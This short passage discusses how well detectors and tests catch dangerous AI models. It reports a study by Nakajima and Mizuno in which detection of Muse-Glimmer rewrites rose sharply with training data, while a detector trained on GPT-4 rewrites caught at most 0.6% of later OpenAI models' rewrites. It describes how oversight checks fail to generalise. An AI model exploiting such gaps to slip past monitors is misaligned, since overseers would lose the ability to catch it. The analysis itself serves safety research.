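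Phantoms and warning signs can show that a test has changed, but not how many dangerous models it now misses. Nakajima and Mizuno could raise detection of Muse-Glimmer from 3.8% to 97.4% because they had thousands of its rewrites to train on. A developer has almost no confirmed dangerous models, and any it finds may soon be out of date. In the study, a detector trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model.
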